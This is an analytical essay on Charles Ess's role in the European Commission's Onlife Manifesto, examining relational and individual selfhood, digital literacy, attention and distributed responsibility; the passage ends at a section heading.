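# Charles Ess and the Onlife Manifesto: relational selves, responsibility and democracy

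## The Onlife Initiative and its Manifesto

The Onlife Initiative was a one-year project of the European Commission. It brought together thirteen people, most of them academics, to ask what it means to be human when digital technology is everywhere, and which ideas behind public policy no longer fit such a world. "Onlife" is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's word for life in which it no longer makes sense to ask whether one is online or offline. The group released a short joint text, the Onlife Manifesto, in 2013, and a book of the same name followed in 2015.

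Charles Ess, a philosopher and media scholar at the University of Oslo, was one of the thirteen. With the rest of the group, he endorsed the idea of the relational self, which is made up, wholly or largely, of its relationships with others. But he feared for equality and democracy if this idea displaced that of the individual self, a separate, rational person who decides for herself.

### How the group worked

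DG Connect, the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, launched the project in February 2012. Nicole Dewandre, an adviser to the department's director-general, initiated it, and Floridi chaired it. The philosopher Judith Simon, who took part, described the work in *The ONLIFE Initiative*. The members met five times in Brussels, for two half-days each time, and wrote about 1,000 words apiece before each meeting. Dewandre and Floridi supplied a background note to start the discussion, but the organisers fixed little else in advance. The members decided to write a manifesto only at their third meeting, and they spent much of the last two drafting it.

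In *The Onlife Manifesto*, Dewandre (2013) complained to a conference of internet researchers that her colleagues in policymaking still worked as if perfect knowledge would lead to perfect action. She contrasted this with the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's view that human action is unpredictable and irreversible, and that people need the presence of others to experience who they are.

Accounts differ on the size of the group. It had 15 scholars according to the preface to the joint text, the Onlife Initiative's *The Onlife Manifesto* (2015). Floridi (2015), in his introduction to *The Onlife Manifesto*, the book built around that text, names 13 people: himself, Dewandre, Ess, Simon, the philosophers May Thorseth and Peter-Paul Verbeek, the legal scholars Ugo Pagallo and Mireille Hildebrandt, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, the neuroscientist Yiannis Laouris, the sociologist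 Claire Lobet-Maris, Sarah Oates from journalism studies, and Stefana Broadbent, who teaches digital anthropology. Simon also counts 13. Dewandre's figure of 12 scholars matches if she left herself out, so 13 is better supported.

DG Connect presented the Manifesto in Brussels on 8 February 2013. The Commission had organised the work and hosted the launch, but the book carries a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily the official opinion of the European Union. Floridi adds that any part of the book without a named author is a collaborative work that every member endorsed. No paragraph of the Manifesto can therefore be attributed to Ess alone, although he was the Initiative's editor, alongside Floridi as chair and Dewandre as rapporteur.

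Ess came to the project from digital media ethics, where he compares how cultures think about technology, selfhood and privacy. He gives his view of the project in three texts. The shortest, *Commentary on The Onlife Manifesto* (2015), annotates selected paragraphs. The other two are a full chapter for the book, on the future of democracy and equality, and an article written with Simon for the journal *Philosophy & Technology*.

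### Concept reengineering and the four transformations

The project's subtitle was "a concept reengineering exercise". In its background document, the group argued that people perceive the world only through concepts. When technology changes the world quickly, the old concepts stop fitting, and people come to fear what they cannot make sense of. The group therefore proposed redesigning the concepts before writing policy. It put aside direct recommendations on subjects such as data protection and worked instead on the concepts those rules depend on, including privacy and responsibility.

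The background document treats gloomy forecasts as a frequent sign of inadequate concepts. This inference is weak, since people can also fear something because they understand it well. Simon's commentary in Floridi's volume gives an example. She thought the Manifesto seemed to suggest that nation states had lost much of their power, and she responded by pointing to the newly exposed mass surveillance by the American and British secret services. The old idea of a state that watches its citizens fitted those facts rather well.

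The group traced the misfit to four transformations that information and communication technologies (ICTs) bring about. ICTs are computers, networks, phones and the services that run on them.

- **Reality and virtuality blur.** People lie about their age on dating sites, and the background document leaves open whether this damages trust or gives them a little of the cover that everyone needs. A murder in a game that someone plays alone may be a private matter. It is harder to say which rules apply once other people are behind the characters.
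- **Human, machine and nature blur.** Medical devices are the plainest case. A pacemaker is a machine, yet the person who wears one can hardly treat it as something separate from her body.
- **Information goes from scarce to abundant.** Carrying a phone across town or buying a book leaves a record. Attention now runs short, where information once did.
- **Interactions come before entities.** This is the hardest of the four to picture. The background document takes the European Union as its example: officials ask what the Union should be and how to overcome its fragmentation, when they should ask how well its parts deal with one another. A messaging app is a homelier case, since its features matter less than whom one can reach through it.

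The group applied the last of these to people as well. On this view, a person's identity results from all of their interactions rather than existing complete beforehand. The Manifesto's account of the self starts from this idea.

### The relational free self

According to the Onlife Initiative, modern societies hold two contradictory accounts of the self (§ 4.1). In politics they treat the person as free, often taking "free" to mean autonomous, rational, well-informed and disconnected from everybody else. In science they treat the same person as an object of study whose behaviour can be fully analysed and predicted. Those who study causes and incentives in this way often want to influence or control what people do.

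The Manifesto contains no worked example, but a consent button on a website shows the difficulty. The law may treat the click as the informed choice of an independent adult, while the company that runs the site may have tested several versions of the button to find which one most visitors press. If the visitor knew what she was doing, as the law assumes, she needs no protection, but if she can be steered, as the company assumes, there is little point in asking for her consent. A policymaker who switches between these views can justify leaving people alone with systems that steer them, or steering them for their own good, without a settled idea of the person that would count against either. The group names profiling, targeted advertising and price discrimination as practices that already make freedom and equality harder to experience in public (§ 2.2).

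The Manifesto answers that selves are "both free and social" (§ 4.2). People exercise freedom among constraints and affordances (what their surroundings make possible), and their selves come out of relationships with other people, artefacts and nature. The group calls this being "free with elasticity". In economics, elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to a change in another, so the phrase presumably means that circumstances influence people without determining what they do. If so, it accounts for what is true in both modern pictures of the self. Scientists find regularities because people respond to their context, and the regularities have exceptions because the response is not mechanical. The group asks policymakers to stop assuming that people are disembodied reasoners and to build on "an inherently relational free self".

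The word "free" matters in that formula because the group denies that anyone has to choose between liberty and belonging. This fits its general preference for "dual pairs" over opposites. Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, thought even dual pairs were too tidy and argued in her commentary against thinking in pairs at all. A more serious gap is that § 4.2 gives no guidance on what to do when a relationship, such as one with a family or a state, restricts the person it helped to form.

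Two other members qualified the argument in Floridi's volume. Ganascia, a computer scientist, agreed that selves are both free and social but did not think this was new. He argued that the Girondins and the Montagnards fought over the same tension in the French Revolution, and that only the technology that now mediates it has changed. Floridi conceded that historians have more balanced accounts of modernity, and said that the Manifesto uses "modernity" as a label for a set of ideas. This concession barely weakens the argument, which depends on how governments think and not on what every modern philosopher believed. But the Manifesto cites no law or policy that rests on the disconnected self. The closest thing to evidence is Dewandre's testimony about her own workplace, which concerns the dream of perfect knowledge rather than the disconnected self.

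The point was also easy to miss. In *Attention, please!*, a response to the Brussels launch, Theresa Züger (2013) read the Manifesto as defending the human being as a rational and free individual, which is close to the view the Manifesto asks policymakers to resist in § 4.2.

In his commentary, Ess wrote that the shift towards relational selves entails a shift towards virtue ethics, a consequence that the joint text does not state. Virtue ethics starts from good character, practised habits and a flourishing life, before rules or consequences. Simon and Ess (2015), in *The onlife initiative*, name it as one grounding for the Manifesto's practical proposals, which concern digital literacy and attention.

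### Literacy and attention

The group defines digital literacy as the ability to see how far technologies shape one's actions, perceptions and even morals, and to shape the technologies critically in return. It distinguishes a society with this ability from a population that can use computers. It again criticizes the dream of knowing and controlling everything, which it thinks leads people to treat others as instruments and to push past every limit (§ 4.3). Both habits damage public life, which needs self-restraint and respect. Nobody can assess and shape technologies from a neutral place outside technology, so the group's motto is "building the raft while swimming" (§ 4.4). Floridi adapted it from the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea.

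These paragraphs name no school subject, skill or institution, and the members' commentaries show how much they left undecided. Floridi complained that the "overbearing presence of the book", after so many centuries, makes other forms of education hard to imagine. Ess, by contrast, warned readers not to be misled by the word "digital" and asked for continuing attention to literacy-print, his term for the skills of reading and writing that came with handwriting and the printed book. He argued that writing helps to form the individual, autonomous self that robust democracies require. Both men had endorsed the same paragraph on literacy, but their views would lead an education ministry to rather different curricula.

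The proposal on attention is more definite. The Onlife Initiative argues that earlier ideas of rationality assumed accumulating information would bring understanding and then control (§ 4.5). Now that information is abundant, the limit is people's capacity to attend to it. Broadbent and Lobet-Maris (2015) quote the economist Herbert Simon, who made this point in the early 1970s: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon concluded that people must allocate attention efficiently. The Initiative objects to treating attention only as a resource to trade or to channel into work, because the ability to direct one's own attention is a condition of autonomy, responsibility and a sense of meaning (§ 4.6). Attention is also part of the relational self, since language, empathy and collaboration depend on it.

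The group concludes from this that attention deserves protection, just as organs should not be traded on the market. It wants to link respect for attention to fundamental rights such as privacy and bodily integrity. It also wants the default settings of devices and services to protect attention, so that protection does not depend on informed choice alone.

The comparison between attention and organs is too strong. A person who sells a kidney does not get it back, whereas most employees sell some of their attention every working day and few people think that wrong. The group does not say where acceptable trade in attention ends. Floridi suggested in his commentary that time is what is ultimately finite and impossible to replace. Pagallo, a legal scholar, thought the group should have put more emphasis on default settings, and he was probably right, because a regulator can inspect a default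 but not a "sense of meaning".

### Requests, reception and uptake

At the end of the book, the group admitted that few, if any, of its recommendations were ready to use, and proposed a second phase of work on governance, responsibility and attention. It also wanted Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, to support the social sciences and humanities, genuine cooperation between disciplines, and the involvement of citizens.

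Züger counted about 150 participants at the Manifesto's launch in Brussels, and Simon records responses from Nokia, Microsoft, AT&T and Google, as well as from consumer organisations and politicians. Züger found many of the claims vague, including the call for a fairer balance of power between authorities, companies and citizens, but she thought the treatment of attention was the most innovative part. She also noted that no one used the phrase "digital feudalism" until a speaker from the private sector did.

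The European Parliament held a workshop on the project on 2 December 2014, which was also the book launch, according to the European Commission's *Being human in a hyperconnected era* (2014). In the Parliament's announcement, *Being human in a hyper-connected era*, Ide-Kostic (2014) asked whether autonomy is still "a good proxy for freedom" now that relationships are central to life. Ess sat on the panel and, according to Vrscaj's *What makes us human in a hyper-connected era?* (2014), said that technologies are more than tools because they and people reshape each other. In a review of *The Onlife Manifesto*, the librarian Greg Morgan (2015) urged every information professional to join the debate, though he found some repetition and wanted firmer editing.

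There is little evidence that the Initiative affected policy. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research database, the Commission invited research proposals in 2014 on how technology changes notions such as identity, privacy and relationships, under the title *Human-centric Digital Age*. The subject is close to what the group had asked for, but this does not show that the Initiative prompted the call. In mid-2024 or later, Altmetric's page tracking mentions of *The Onlife Manifesto* showed 257 citations and only two policy sources, a small number for a text addressed to policymakers. As of 2026, little other evidence has emerged that links a law or programme to the proposals on the self, literacy or attention.

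Floridi's term "onlife" has spread more widely than the proposals, especially in Italian education. Bondi (2023), writing for a regional school office, described the national School 4.0 plan as a way to fit teaching to "una vita on life". Balzano (2025) still credits Floridi with the term in an article on AI and schooling.

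## Ess's chapter: why relational selves may put equality at risk

In his chapter *The Onlife Manifesto: Philosophical Backgrounds, Media Usages, and the Futures of Democracy and Equality*, Ess (2015) explained why he feared that equality, including equality between women and men, would suffer if the relational self replaced the individual self rather than adding to it.

Ess draws on the philosophy of mind, the history of media, privacy law and Chinese internet policy. His material includes observations and historical correlations, and his conclusion is a prediction.

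### An idea older than the internet

Ess begins by arguing that most of the Manifesto's philosophy predates the internet. He finds three of the four transformations in the work of earlier thinkers, all except the move from scarce to abundant information. These thinkers rejected Cartesian dualism, Descartes's doctrine that the mind is wholly separate from the body. Ess thinks this dualism lay behind the sharp distinction many writers of the 1990s drew between the virtual and the real. John Perry Barlow, a campaigner for internet freedom, contrasted cyberspace with "meatspace", and some feminists hoped that women could escape subordination by leaving their bodies behind online. Other feminists objected early on, including Allucquere Stone, who called forgetting the body an "old Cartesian trick".

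Philosophers in phenomenology, the study of first-person experience, had already dropped the split. Ess's main example is Maurice Natanson, who wrote in 1970 that consciousness is always consciousness of something, so a self is involved with the world from the start. "I am my body," Natanson wrote, meaning that he neither owned his body nor lived inside it. The German philosopher Barbara Becker, drawing partly on her own experience of cancer, later coined *Leibsubjekt*, or "body-subject", for a person whose mental life is inseparable from her body. Enactivism, a more recent view in the study of the mind, holds that thinking takes shape through an organism's physical interaction with its surroundings. In feminist ethics, Carol Gilligan argued that people make moral decisions within a "web of relationships" rather than as lone reasoners.

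Even the blurring of human and machine has a precedent. In Martin Heidegger's example, a carpenter absorbed in hammering does not experience the hammer as a separate object. Ess therefore calls the group's interest in relationships a "renewed focus".

His warning about the word "digital" rests on the same idea of the body. A phone takes in voice and light and gives out sound and images, but its user sees, hears and touches as people always have. People remain embodied and, in his term, "analogue", at least until someone re-engineers them. Ess concludes that each person has a single identity, anchored in one body, both online and offline. In *At the intersections between internet studies and philosophy*, Ess (2012) wrote approvingly of philosophies that find autonomy "through, rather than against, embodiment". So he never reduces the self entirely to its relationships.

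The texts Ess cites support this history well, but the history supports the rest of his argument less than its length suggests. Phenomenologists describe what they take selves to be like in any century. If they are right, a reader in 1750 was as relational as a Facebook user. Ess therefore needs something that changes over time, and he points to the side of themselves that people in a given society emphasise.

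### Medium theory and the two selves

Medium theory, from Marshall McLuhan and Walter Ong, is the idea that a society's main means of communication shapes its people and institutions. McLuhan argued that people make tools to extend themselves and that the tools then change their users. Ong distinguished cultures that rely on speech from those that rely on writing and print. Radio, television and their successors brought what he called secondary orality, speech-like communication in a society that can already read and write. The teaching site *orality and writing in hypermedia* quotes his description of it as "based permanently on the use of writing and print".

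Ess connects each of these with a kind of self. He links literacy-print with the individual self. This is plausible because someone who reads alone can stop, turn back, compare two passages and disagree with the author without facing him, and someone who writes has to organise her own views. Conversation takes place with other people, carries tone and feeling, and calls for a response. Electric media bring some of this back, and Ess thinks they favour a more relational and more emotional self.

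He means a difference of degree. In the summary of a talk that November, Ess (2012) placed selves on two continua, from individual to relational and from rational to emotive, and suggested that electric media from radio onwards favour the relational and emotive ends. He had made the argument before the Onlife Initiative existed, warning in *Brave New Worlds?* (Ess, 2010) that secondary orality brought anti-democratic dangers. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, whose doctoral committee included Ess, summarised that earlier version in his thesis, *Net Recommendation* (Wong, 2012). According to Wong, Ess described a "smeared-out self", spread across text messages, social networks and email, with hundreds of possible relationships that a person takes up one at a time.

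Ess generally calls the link between print and the individual self a correlation. The two rose together in modern Europe, along with liberal democracy, but that does not show which caused which, or whether something else caused all three.

### Changing ideas of privacy

Ess's evidence that selves are changing comes mostly from how people treat privacy. He points to young people who share on social networks what an earlier generation kept private, and who copy music and films without regard to the owner. The Pirate Party, a political movement that grew out of file sharing, attacks intellectual property law as too individual and too exclusive. Ess reads these habits, and the legal changes he says follow them, as signs of a less individual idea of what belongs to a person.

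He finds the same idea in philosophy, in Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as "contextual integrity". Nissenbaum defines privacy as a right to an appropriate flow of information, and what is appropriate depends on the context. Suppose a patient tells her physician about an illness. Their roles create a medical context, and she expects its norms to hold. The physician may pass the details to a specialist who is helping to treat her, but he violates her privacy if he sells them to a drug company, even though selling information may be proper in a marketplace. If privacy meant secrecy, the two disclosures would be equivalent, since in both cases someone new learns about the illness. Nissenbaum distinguishes them by the people's relationship and what they may expect of each other.

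Ess is right that this is a relational account of privacy. But patients expected discretion from their doctors long before electric media, so the example does not show that anyone's sense of self has changed.

His Scandinavian example is more concrete. Danes and Norwegians often discuss privacy as *privatlivet*, private life, and *intimsfære*, the intimate sphere, which includes the people closest to someone. Norway's research ethics guidelines require researchers to protect those relationships as well as the individual subject. A researcher who interviews a man about his depression would therefore have to consider his wife's privacy too. Both countries also apply the European Union's rules on individual data protection. Relational and individual privacy thus coexist in two established democracies, which fits Ess's later hopes better than his fears.

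In East Asia, Ess sees movement in the opposite direction. Younger people in Japan and Thailand have begun to demand individual privacy. He reports that in China, where privacy once had mainly negative connotations, it is now seen as good and has entered the law. He suggests that East and West may be converging on a self that combines individual and relational emphases. He also thought that the Arab uprisings of 2011 might belong to a wider movement towards individual selves and democracy. His later essay *Democracy and the Internet* counts the "Arab Winter" that followed among the developments that undermined early optimism about the internet.

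Ess observes new habits, guidelines and laws, and infers that electric media produced them. This inference is hard to reconcile with East Asia, where, by Ess's account, people took up the same media and became more individual.

### From relationships to hierarchy

Ess's warning depends on his claim that relational selves have historically gone with hierarchical societies and undemocratic regimes. He gives the reasons only briefly, but they can be filled in. He means a self made up entirely of its relationships, from the family through society to the supernatural order. If a daughter's place in her family makes her who she is, she can hardly reject that place without rejecting herself, and the same goes for a subject's place under his king. Liberal democracy needs people who can stand back from their roles, judge a government for themselves and withdraw their support from it. It also treats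 them as equals, whatever their roles. Ess writes that the autonomous individual "justifies and requires" such a society.

This is another historical correlation, and Ess does not count cases. He acknowledges in a note that Hildebrandt gave him references on power in stateless societies that refine and revise this account.

He borrows a distinction from the sociologist Anthony Giddens to describe what is at stake today. Emancipatory politics aims to free people from exploitation, inequality and oppression, as in a campaign to let married women open their own bank accounts. Life politics is about how to live once people have that freedom, for example whether to work fewer hours or give up meat. Wong associates emancipatory politics with knowledge, autonomy and equality, and life politics with authenticity, individuality and diversity.

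Ess asks whether life politics builds on the older values or abandons them. A more relational society can keep equality if people treat it as the basis for choosing how to live, but life politics doesn't oblige them to defend it if they come to see it as one lifestyle among others.

The question is a good one, but the distinction does not match Ess's two selves very well. Wong describes life politics as making individual choice the most important value, and he says that late modern people still prize autonomy and equality. Someone absorbed in designing her own life is therefore quite unlike a person who exists only through her relationships.

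### What Ess takes from Confucian China

Ess then turns to China, where relational selves are well established. He draws on Wong, who compared Confucian ethics with the Chinese Communist Party's statements about the internet. Wong explains that in the Confucian tradition, human beings become persons by fulfilling their roles in relationships, above all as parents, children, siblings, spouses, friends, rulers or ministers. The family is the model for the rest of society. Modern Chinese thought also distinguishes a small self, concerned with personal interest, from a great self, concerned with the good of the country, and ranks the great self higher.

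Wong found a similar order of priority in two official documents from 2010, a report for party officials and a white paper for foreign readers. Both describe the internet as benefiting mainly the country and its economy, government and culture. The white paper promises citizens freedom and privacy of correspondence, as long as they do not infringe on the interests of the state or the collective. A newspaper series from the same year told internet users to be noble practitioners of "network morality". Wong cautioned that such texts give the Party's view of the internet, and that many Chinese people may disagree with it.

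Ess concludes that when the small self and the great self conflict, the small self has to give way and lose its autonomy and privacy. He accepts Wong's argument that some free expression and free trade could survive in a Confucian China, but he thinks equality could not. He calls it "simply an untenable, if not frankly undesirable value" in that setting, because people there practise subordination to the government as a virtue. Ess says that he does not mean to judge Confucian societies as deficient. He uses them as an analogy to argue that if Western selves become relational in the same way, Western societies may lose equality too.

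Wong's thesis supports the premises of this argument better than its conclusion. Ess quotes the philosopher Mary Bockover as saying that Western values, including equality, "are incompatible with Confucian values". In the published thesis, that sentence is Wong's own formulation of one of Bockover's premises, and he goes on to say that there is good reason to doubt it. Wong does concede that Confucianism lacks a notion of personal and political autonomy, and Ess could have built on that. But a lack of autonomy does not by itself imply a lack of equality, and Ess supplies most of the link himself. In *Confucian Social Media*, Wong also argued that critics should reconsider the liberal attack on China's internet policy if Confucian values are a legitimate option in their own right.

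### Hybrid selves

Ess does not think that the West must follow this path. He finds examples of people who are thoroughly relational online but still keep something to themselves in what he calls "third spaces", which are neither strictly private nor fully public. In 2002, Elizabeth Bassett and Kate O'Riordan studied one such space, an online forum for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. Members wrote things there that they said they would not tell some people, such as their families. Bassett and O'Riordan called this "partial privacy". They also called the members' sense of control an illusion, since outsiders could get in.

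Ess's closest example is a Danish personal blog, *Huskebloggen* ("The Memory Blog"). Lomborg's case study, *Negotiating privacy through phatic communication*, examined how the blog's author and readers dealt with each other. Phatic communication is talk meant mainly to keep up contact, such as a greeting or a word of sympathy. Through many small exchanges of this kind, the author and readers showed that they were listening and that they cared. They felt some pressure to disclose personal matters, because their relationships grew through disclosure. They also followed a norm against prying, so each kept some individual privacy within a shared personal space.

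The study appears to come from a project that the media scholar Axel Bruns heard Lomborg present in London. In *Blogging as the Collaborative Produsage of Sociality*, Bruns (2009) reports that she examined six months of posts and comments on three Danish blogs and interviewed the bloggers. That is enough to show that relational and individual privacy can coexist online. But the sample is small and the bloggers had chosen an intimate kind of blog, so we can infer little from it about large commercial networks or politics.

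In his account of politics, Ess relies on internet researcher Maria Bakardjieva's concept of "subactivism", the small acts and conversations in private life through which people take a position on moral and political matters. An example might be a woman discussing with friends online whether her employer treats pregnant colleagues fairly. Bakardjieva describes subactivism as the power to be the person one wants to be, according to standards one has chosen. It often stays within the small circle where it starts, but a trigger event can turn it into public protest.

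Ess bases his idea of the hybrid self on these studies. Relationships shape this self, but it keeps some individual autonomy and privacy. There is limited evidence that hybrid selves exist in small settings, but their survival as a political force is only a hope. Ess claims only that they may preserve democracy "at least in local or small scales". He also reads Wong as showing that Confucian politics is compatible with third spaces and subactivism. This suggests that some democratic practices could survive among strongly relational selves, but also that these practices do not guarantee equality. A country might have lively online forums and even local participation while women still rank below men. For this reason Ess is more hopeful about democratic processes than about equality.

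### The case for reading and writing

Ess concludes that societies can choose how much weight to give to the individual and relational sides of the self, partly through the media skills they teach. If they want strong democracy and equality, he argues, they should sustain a high level of literacy-print and perhaps expand it. He calls writing a "technology of the self", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a practice through which people work on themselves to become a certain kind of person, in this case a democratic citizen. He does not ask schools to neglect digital skills, but he sees a "very great risk" in letting them eclipse the older ones.

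Ess takes encouragement from Wong's finding that disagreements about digital media are often about the self. In *From Culture 2.0 to a Network State of Mind*, an article from the thesis, Wong (2013) argued that the internet critic Andrew Keen defends an autonomous, rational self when he defends experts against amateurs. Enthusiasts such as Clay Shirky value participation and sharing because they start from a different idea of the person. If the disagreement is about who people should be, the technology has not settled it, and Ess concludes that people can still choose.

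In the thesis, Wong took no side on Ess's proposal, but he noted that its skills and values belong to a modern self that may no longer be a plausible ideal if digital media have become part of who people are. He thought people might still salvage parts of it and combine them with something new.

Ess's argument that writing lessons protect equality also depends on three claims: electric media weaken the individual self, equality needs that self, and writing can still produce it when screens surround the writer. Ess offers no study in which people who wrote more became more committed to equality. His commentary on the Manifesto also warns that companies such as Facebook and Apple increasingly control the spaces in which people speak, remove what they dislike and rarely resist governments that ask for users' data. That would threaten democracy even if citizens had strong individual selves, and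 more writing at school would not prevent it.

Still, the chapter corrects an ambiguity in the joint text in Floridi's volume, which Ess had endorsed. Of the labels that text attaches to the self of modern politics (§ 4.1), Ess is happy to lose "disembodied" and "disconnected", but he wants to keep a good deal of "autonomous" and "rational" because he believes that equality depends on them. In his commentary on § 4.2, he welcomed research that treats East Asian societies as real examples of relational selfhood, and referred readers to his chapter, where he uses the same societies as a warning. In the Manifesto's phrase "inherently relational free self", the word "free" has to cover everything he is afraid of losing, and the group did not explain how people acquire or keep that freedom.

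Ess gives part of an answer in his comment on § 4.3. He classes digital literacy with secondary orality, so he wants literacy-print to balance it. A school could satisfy § 4.3 by teaching children how a social network selects what they see and how to question that selection. It would still not do all that Ess wants if those children seldom read a book or wrote anything longer than a message.

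## Agency, responsibility and the place of virtue ethics

If relationships make people who they are, it is harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. Modern ethics usually assigns responsibility to the person who chose the harmful act. The Onlife Initiative thought that attempts to identify this person often fail when people and machines act together. Ess hoped that newer accounts of responsibility and autonomy would join the individual and relational sides of the self, so that people could still be held responsible for what they do.

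### Machines that change on their own

According to the joint text in Floridi's volume, modern thinkers treated ethics as a matter for rational, independent individuals. When a product did harm, they blamed its designer, producer, retailer or user (§ 1.3). This works well enough for a kettle with a faulty wire, but some artefacts now change their own state by drawing on growing stores of data (§ 3.2). A program that recommends videos may behave differently in June than it did in January, although nobody has rewritten it. Its designer did not choose the new behaviour, and its users supplied the data without knowing what the program would do with it.

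The group therefore calls for notions of distributed responsibility for outcomes that many people and machines produce together. But it warns that people may mistake shared responsibility for "a license to act irresponsibly", and that leaders in business and government may use it to put off hard decisions (§ 2.1).

Its advice on control uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between *kosmos*, an order that grows without anyone planning it, such as a language, and *taxis*, an order that someone makes for a purpose, such as a railway timetable (§ 3.5). The group thinks that artefacts as a whole have escaped their builders' control and now resemble something that evolves. Compulsive attempts to recover full control will fail. Anyone who wants to intervene must learn which parts of a system to treat as a given environment and which parts people can still construct.

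Engineers at a social network decide how many seconds of viewing count as interest, and they can change that number, but they did not plan the slang and feuds that develop among users and cannot stop them. Pagallo's chapter in Floridi's volume gives some evidence that planning has limits. Spam and identity theft increased over a decade despite harsh national laws such as the American anti-spam act of 2003, though they might have increased faster without the laws. The Manifesto also contains no test for telling spontaneous order (*kosmos*) from designed order (*taxis*), and a company has good reason to describe its own design choices as if nobody had planned them.

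### Small acts with large effects

Ess refers in passing to two accounts of distributed responsibility, one by Floridi and one by Simon.

In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2012) asks whether many morally neutral or negligible actions can add up to one that is good or evil. He compares this with how people combine knowledge. Suppose one person knows only that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and another knows only that the car is not in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but together they can work it out. Similarly, he argues, several agents can cause a good or a harm that none of them causes alone. The agents may be people, programs, companies or a mixture.

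Most actions make no moral difference, because their effects are too small or cancel each other out. A reckless driver often hurts nobody because the other drivers are careful, but only so many drivers can be reckless before people get hurt. Small good acts also make no difference unless something combines them. One of Floridi's examples is a credit card from the Co-operative Bank in Britain. The bank gave a charity £15 for each new account and 25p for every £100 that the customer spent. The cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007, mostly through customers' ordinary shopping.

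He judges such outcomes by how they affect those on the receiving end, since a network that includes programs may have no intentions to judge. This approach can account for harms that nobody intended. The bank card is a poor example, though, because someone at the bank designed the scheme to raise money and customers chose a charity card over an ordinary one, so the scheme involved moral intentions from the start. The tragedy of the commons, which he also mentions, is a better example. Each herder does almost no damage by adding one more animal to a shared pasture, but together the herders ruin it.

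### Responsibility for what one knows

Simon's chapter in Floridi's volume concerns epistemic responsibility, the responsibility people have as knowers. People get much of what they know from others, increasingly through search engines, ratings and databases. Simon asks what an individual must do to know responsibly in such a system, and how governments and designers can make that possible. A responsible knower accepts challenges to her claims, gives evidence for them and changes her mind when the evidence changes.

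Simon also considers whether a machine can be responsible, starting from earlier work by Floridi and J. W. Sanders. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts autonomously and adapts. Such an agent can be accountable for an outcome, which here means little more than being its source, but responsibility also requires intention. A driverless car that causes a crash may therefore be accountable, but it cannot be responsible. Simon combines this with the work of the feminist theorist Karen Barad, who locates agency in the relations between people and things but denies that this lessens what people have to answer for.

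Simon also separates being responsible from taking responsibility. A minister who resigns over misconduct she knew nothing about takes responsibility for something she did not do. People can take responsibility even when nobody can establish exactly who caused the harm.

She also wants policymakers to notice differences in power, since a dominant search engine affects what people know far more than any single user does. She found the European Commission's programme for "Responsible Research and Innovation" disappointing. A leaflet on its key areas and goals used the word "responsibility" only twice.

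### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A data broker has sold a scoring company a record showing that she moved house three times in two years. The company's program has learned from past loans that people who move often tend to repay late, so it gives her a low score. The bank has set its cut-off just above that score. A loan officer, who sees only the number, turns her down. In fact she moved to escape a violent husband, and she has never missed a payment.

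Each step is defensible. The broker's record is accurate, the program is right about the average, the bank needs a cut-off somewhere, and the officer followed the rules. The woman has still been refused a loan because she protected herself, and if other lenders buy the same score, they will refuse her too.

Simon cites four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum, whose theory of privacy Ess uses, described in 1997. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a work on machine learning, explains how each of them gets in the way of blame, which requires that someone both caused a harm and acted faultily. All four could arise here:

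- **Many hands.** So many people contributed that it is hard to say whose act caused the refusal.
- **Bugs.** If the scoring company calls the low score a bug, faulty work starts to look like bad luck.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** A loan officer who blames the computer is blaming something that cannot answer for itself.
- **Ownership without liability.** The company owns the program and profits from it, but its contract may disclaim the results.

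Simon's approach adds the question of what each of them should have found out. The scoring company could have checked why frequent movers repay late, and the bank could have asked. The applicant can do little, because she never sees the score. Simon argues in Floridi's volume that people must be able to access, understand and even trick the systems that profile them. She supports Hildebrandt's call for interfaces that show people how this profiling works. Such interfaces would help future applicants contest a refusal, but they do not settle who is responsible for this applicant's refusal.

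### Faultless responsibility

An obvious objection is that if everybody is responsible for something, nobody has to answer for it. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) takes this danger seriously and traces it to the role of intention in ethics. Suppose Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*. If neither of them meant to cause *C*, and people are responsible only for what they intend, then no one is responsible for *C*.

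His remedy is to work backwards from the harm to the network of agents that caused it. Every agent in the network counts as fully responsible, whatever it intended, unless it can show that it was not involved. The agents then change what they do, and the process repeats until the outcome is acceptable.

Floridi takes the backward step from neural networks, where an output error leads to adjustments in the links that produced it. The default comes from strict liability, the legal rule that makes, for example, a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of negligence. Under strict liability, courts did not always need to find a person at fault, so § 1.3 of the Manifesto seems to simplify the past. Finally, everyone must know the rule in advance and know that the others know it, so that they restrain each other.

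He illustrates the idea with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948, the court held all three cyclists who had ridden side by side fully responsible, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. The law also allowed up to three boats to moor side by side on the river Merwede. In 1931, after a fourth boat had joined three others, the court held only the fourth responsible, because moving any of the others would have been much harder.

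In the loan case, the broker, the scoring company, the bank and the officer would all start out fully responsible. The officer might be excused, like the first three boats, if she had no power to overrule the score. But this makes the rule depend heavily on its exceptions. The first three boats were involved, since without them there would have been no row of four, but the court excused them because they could not easily fix the problem. Floridi concedes that applying his rule takes "understanding and insight". He also notes that a successful executive can challenge a boss's immoral policy more easily than a young employee can.

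He admits that the rule will sometimes be unfair to people who could not have prevented a harm, and that it may make them too cautious. A small lender, for example, might stop offering loans. He suggests countering this with incentives and something like insurance, and says the rule is meant to prevent harm, not to punish. This is more convincing for three cyclists, who can talk to each other, than for a data broker who never learns what happened to a record.

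The proposal meets the objection, because somebody is always answerable. It works better as a rule for institutions than as an account of guilt. It also departs from the distinction Simon had adopted, on which responsibility requires intention. Floridi now assigns responsibility regardless of intention and allows that some artificial agents qualify. For Simon, the scoring program could at most be accountable, whereas on Floridi's later view it might count as responsible, in the sense that its behaviour needs correcting.

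### Relational autonomy

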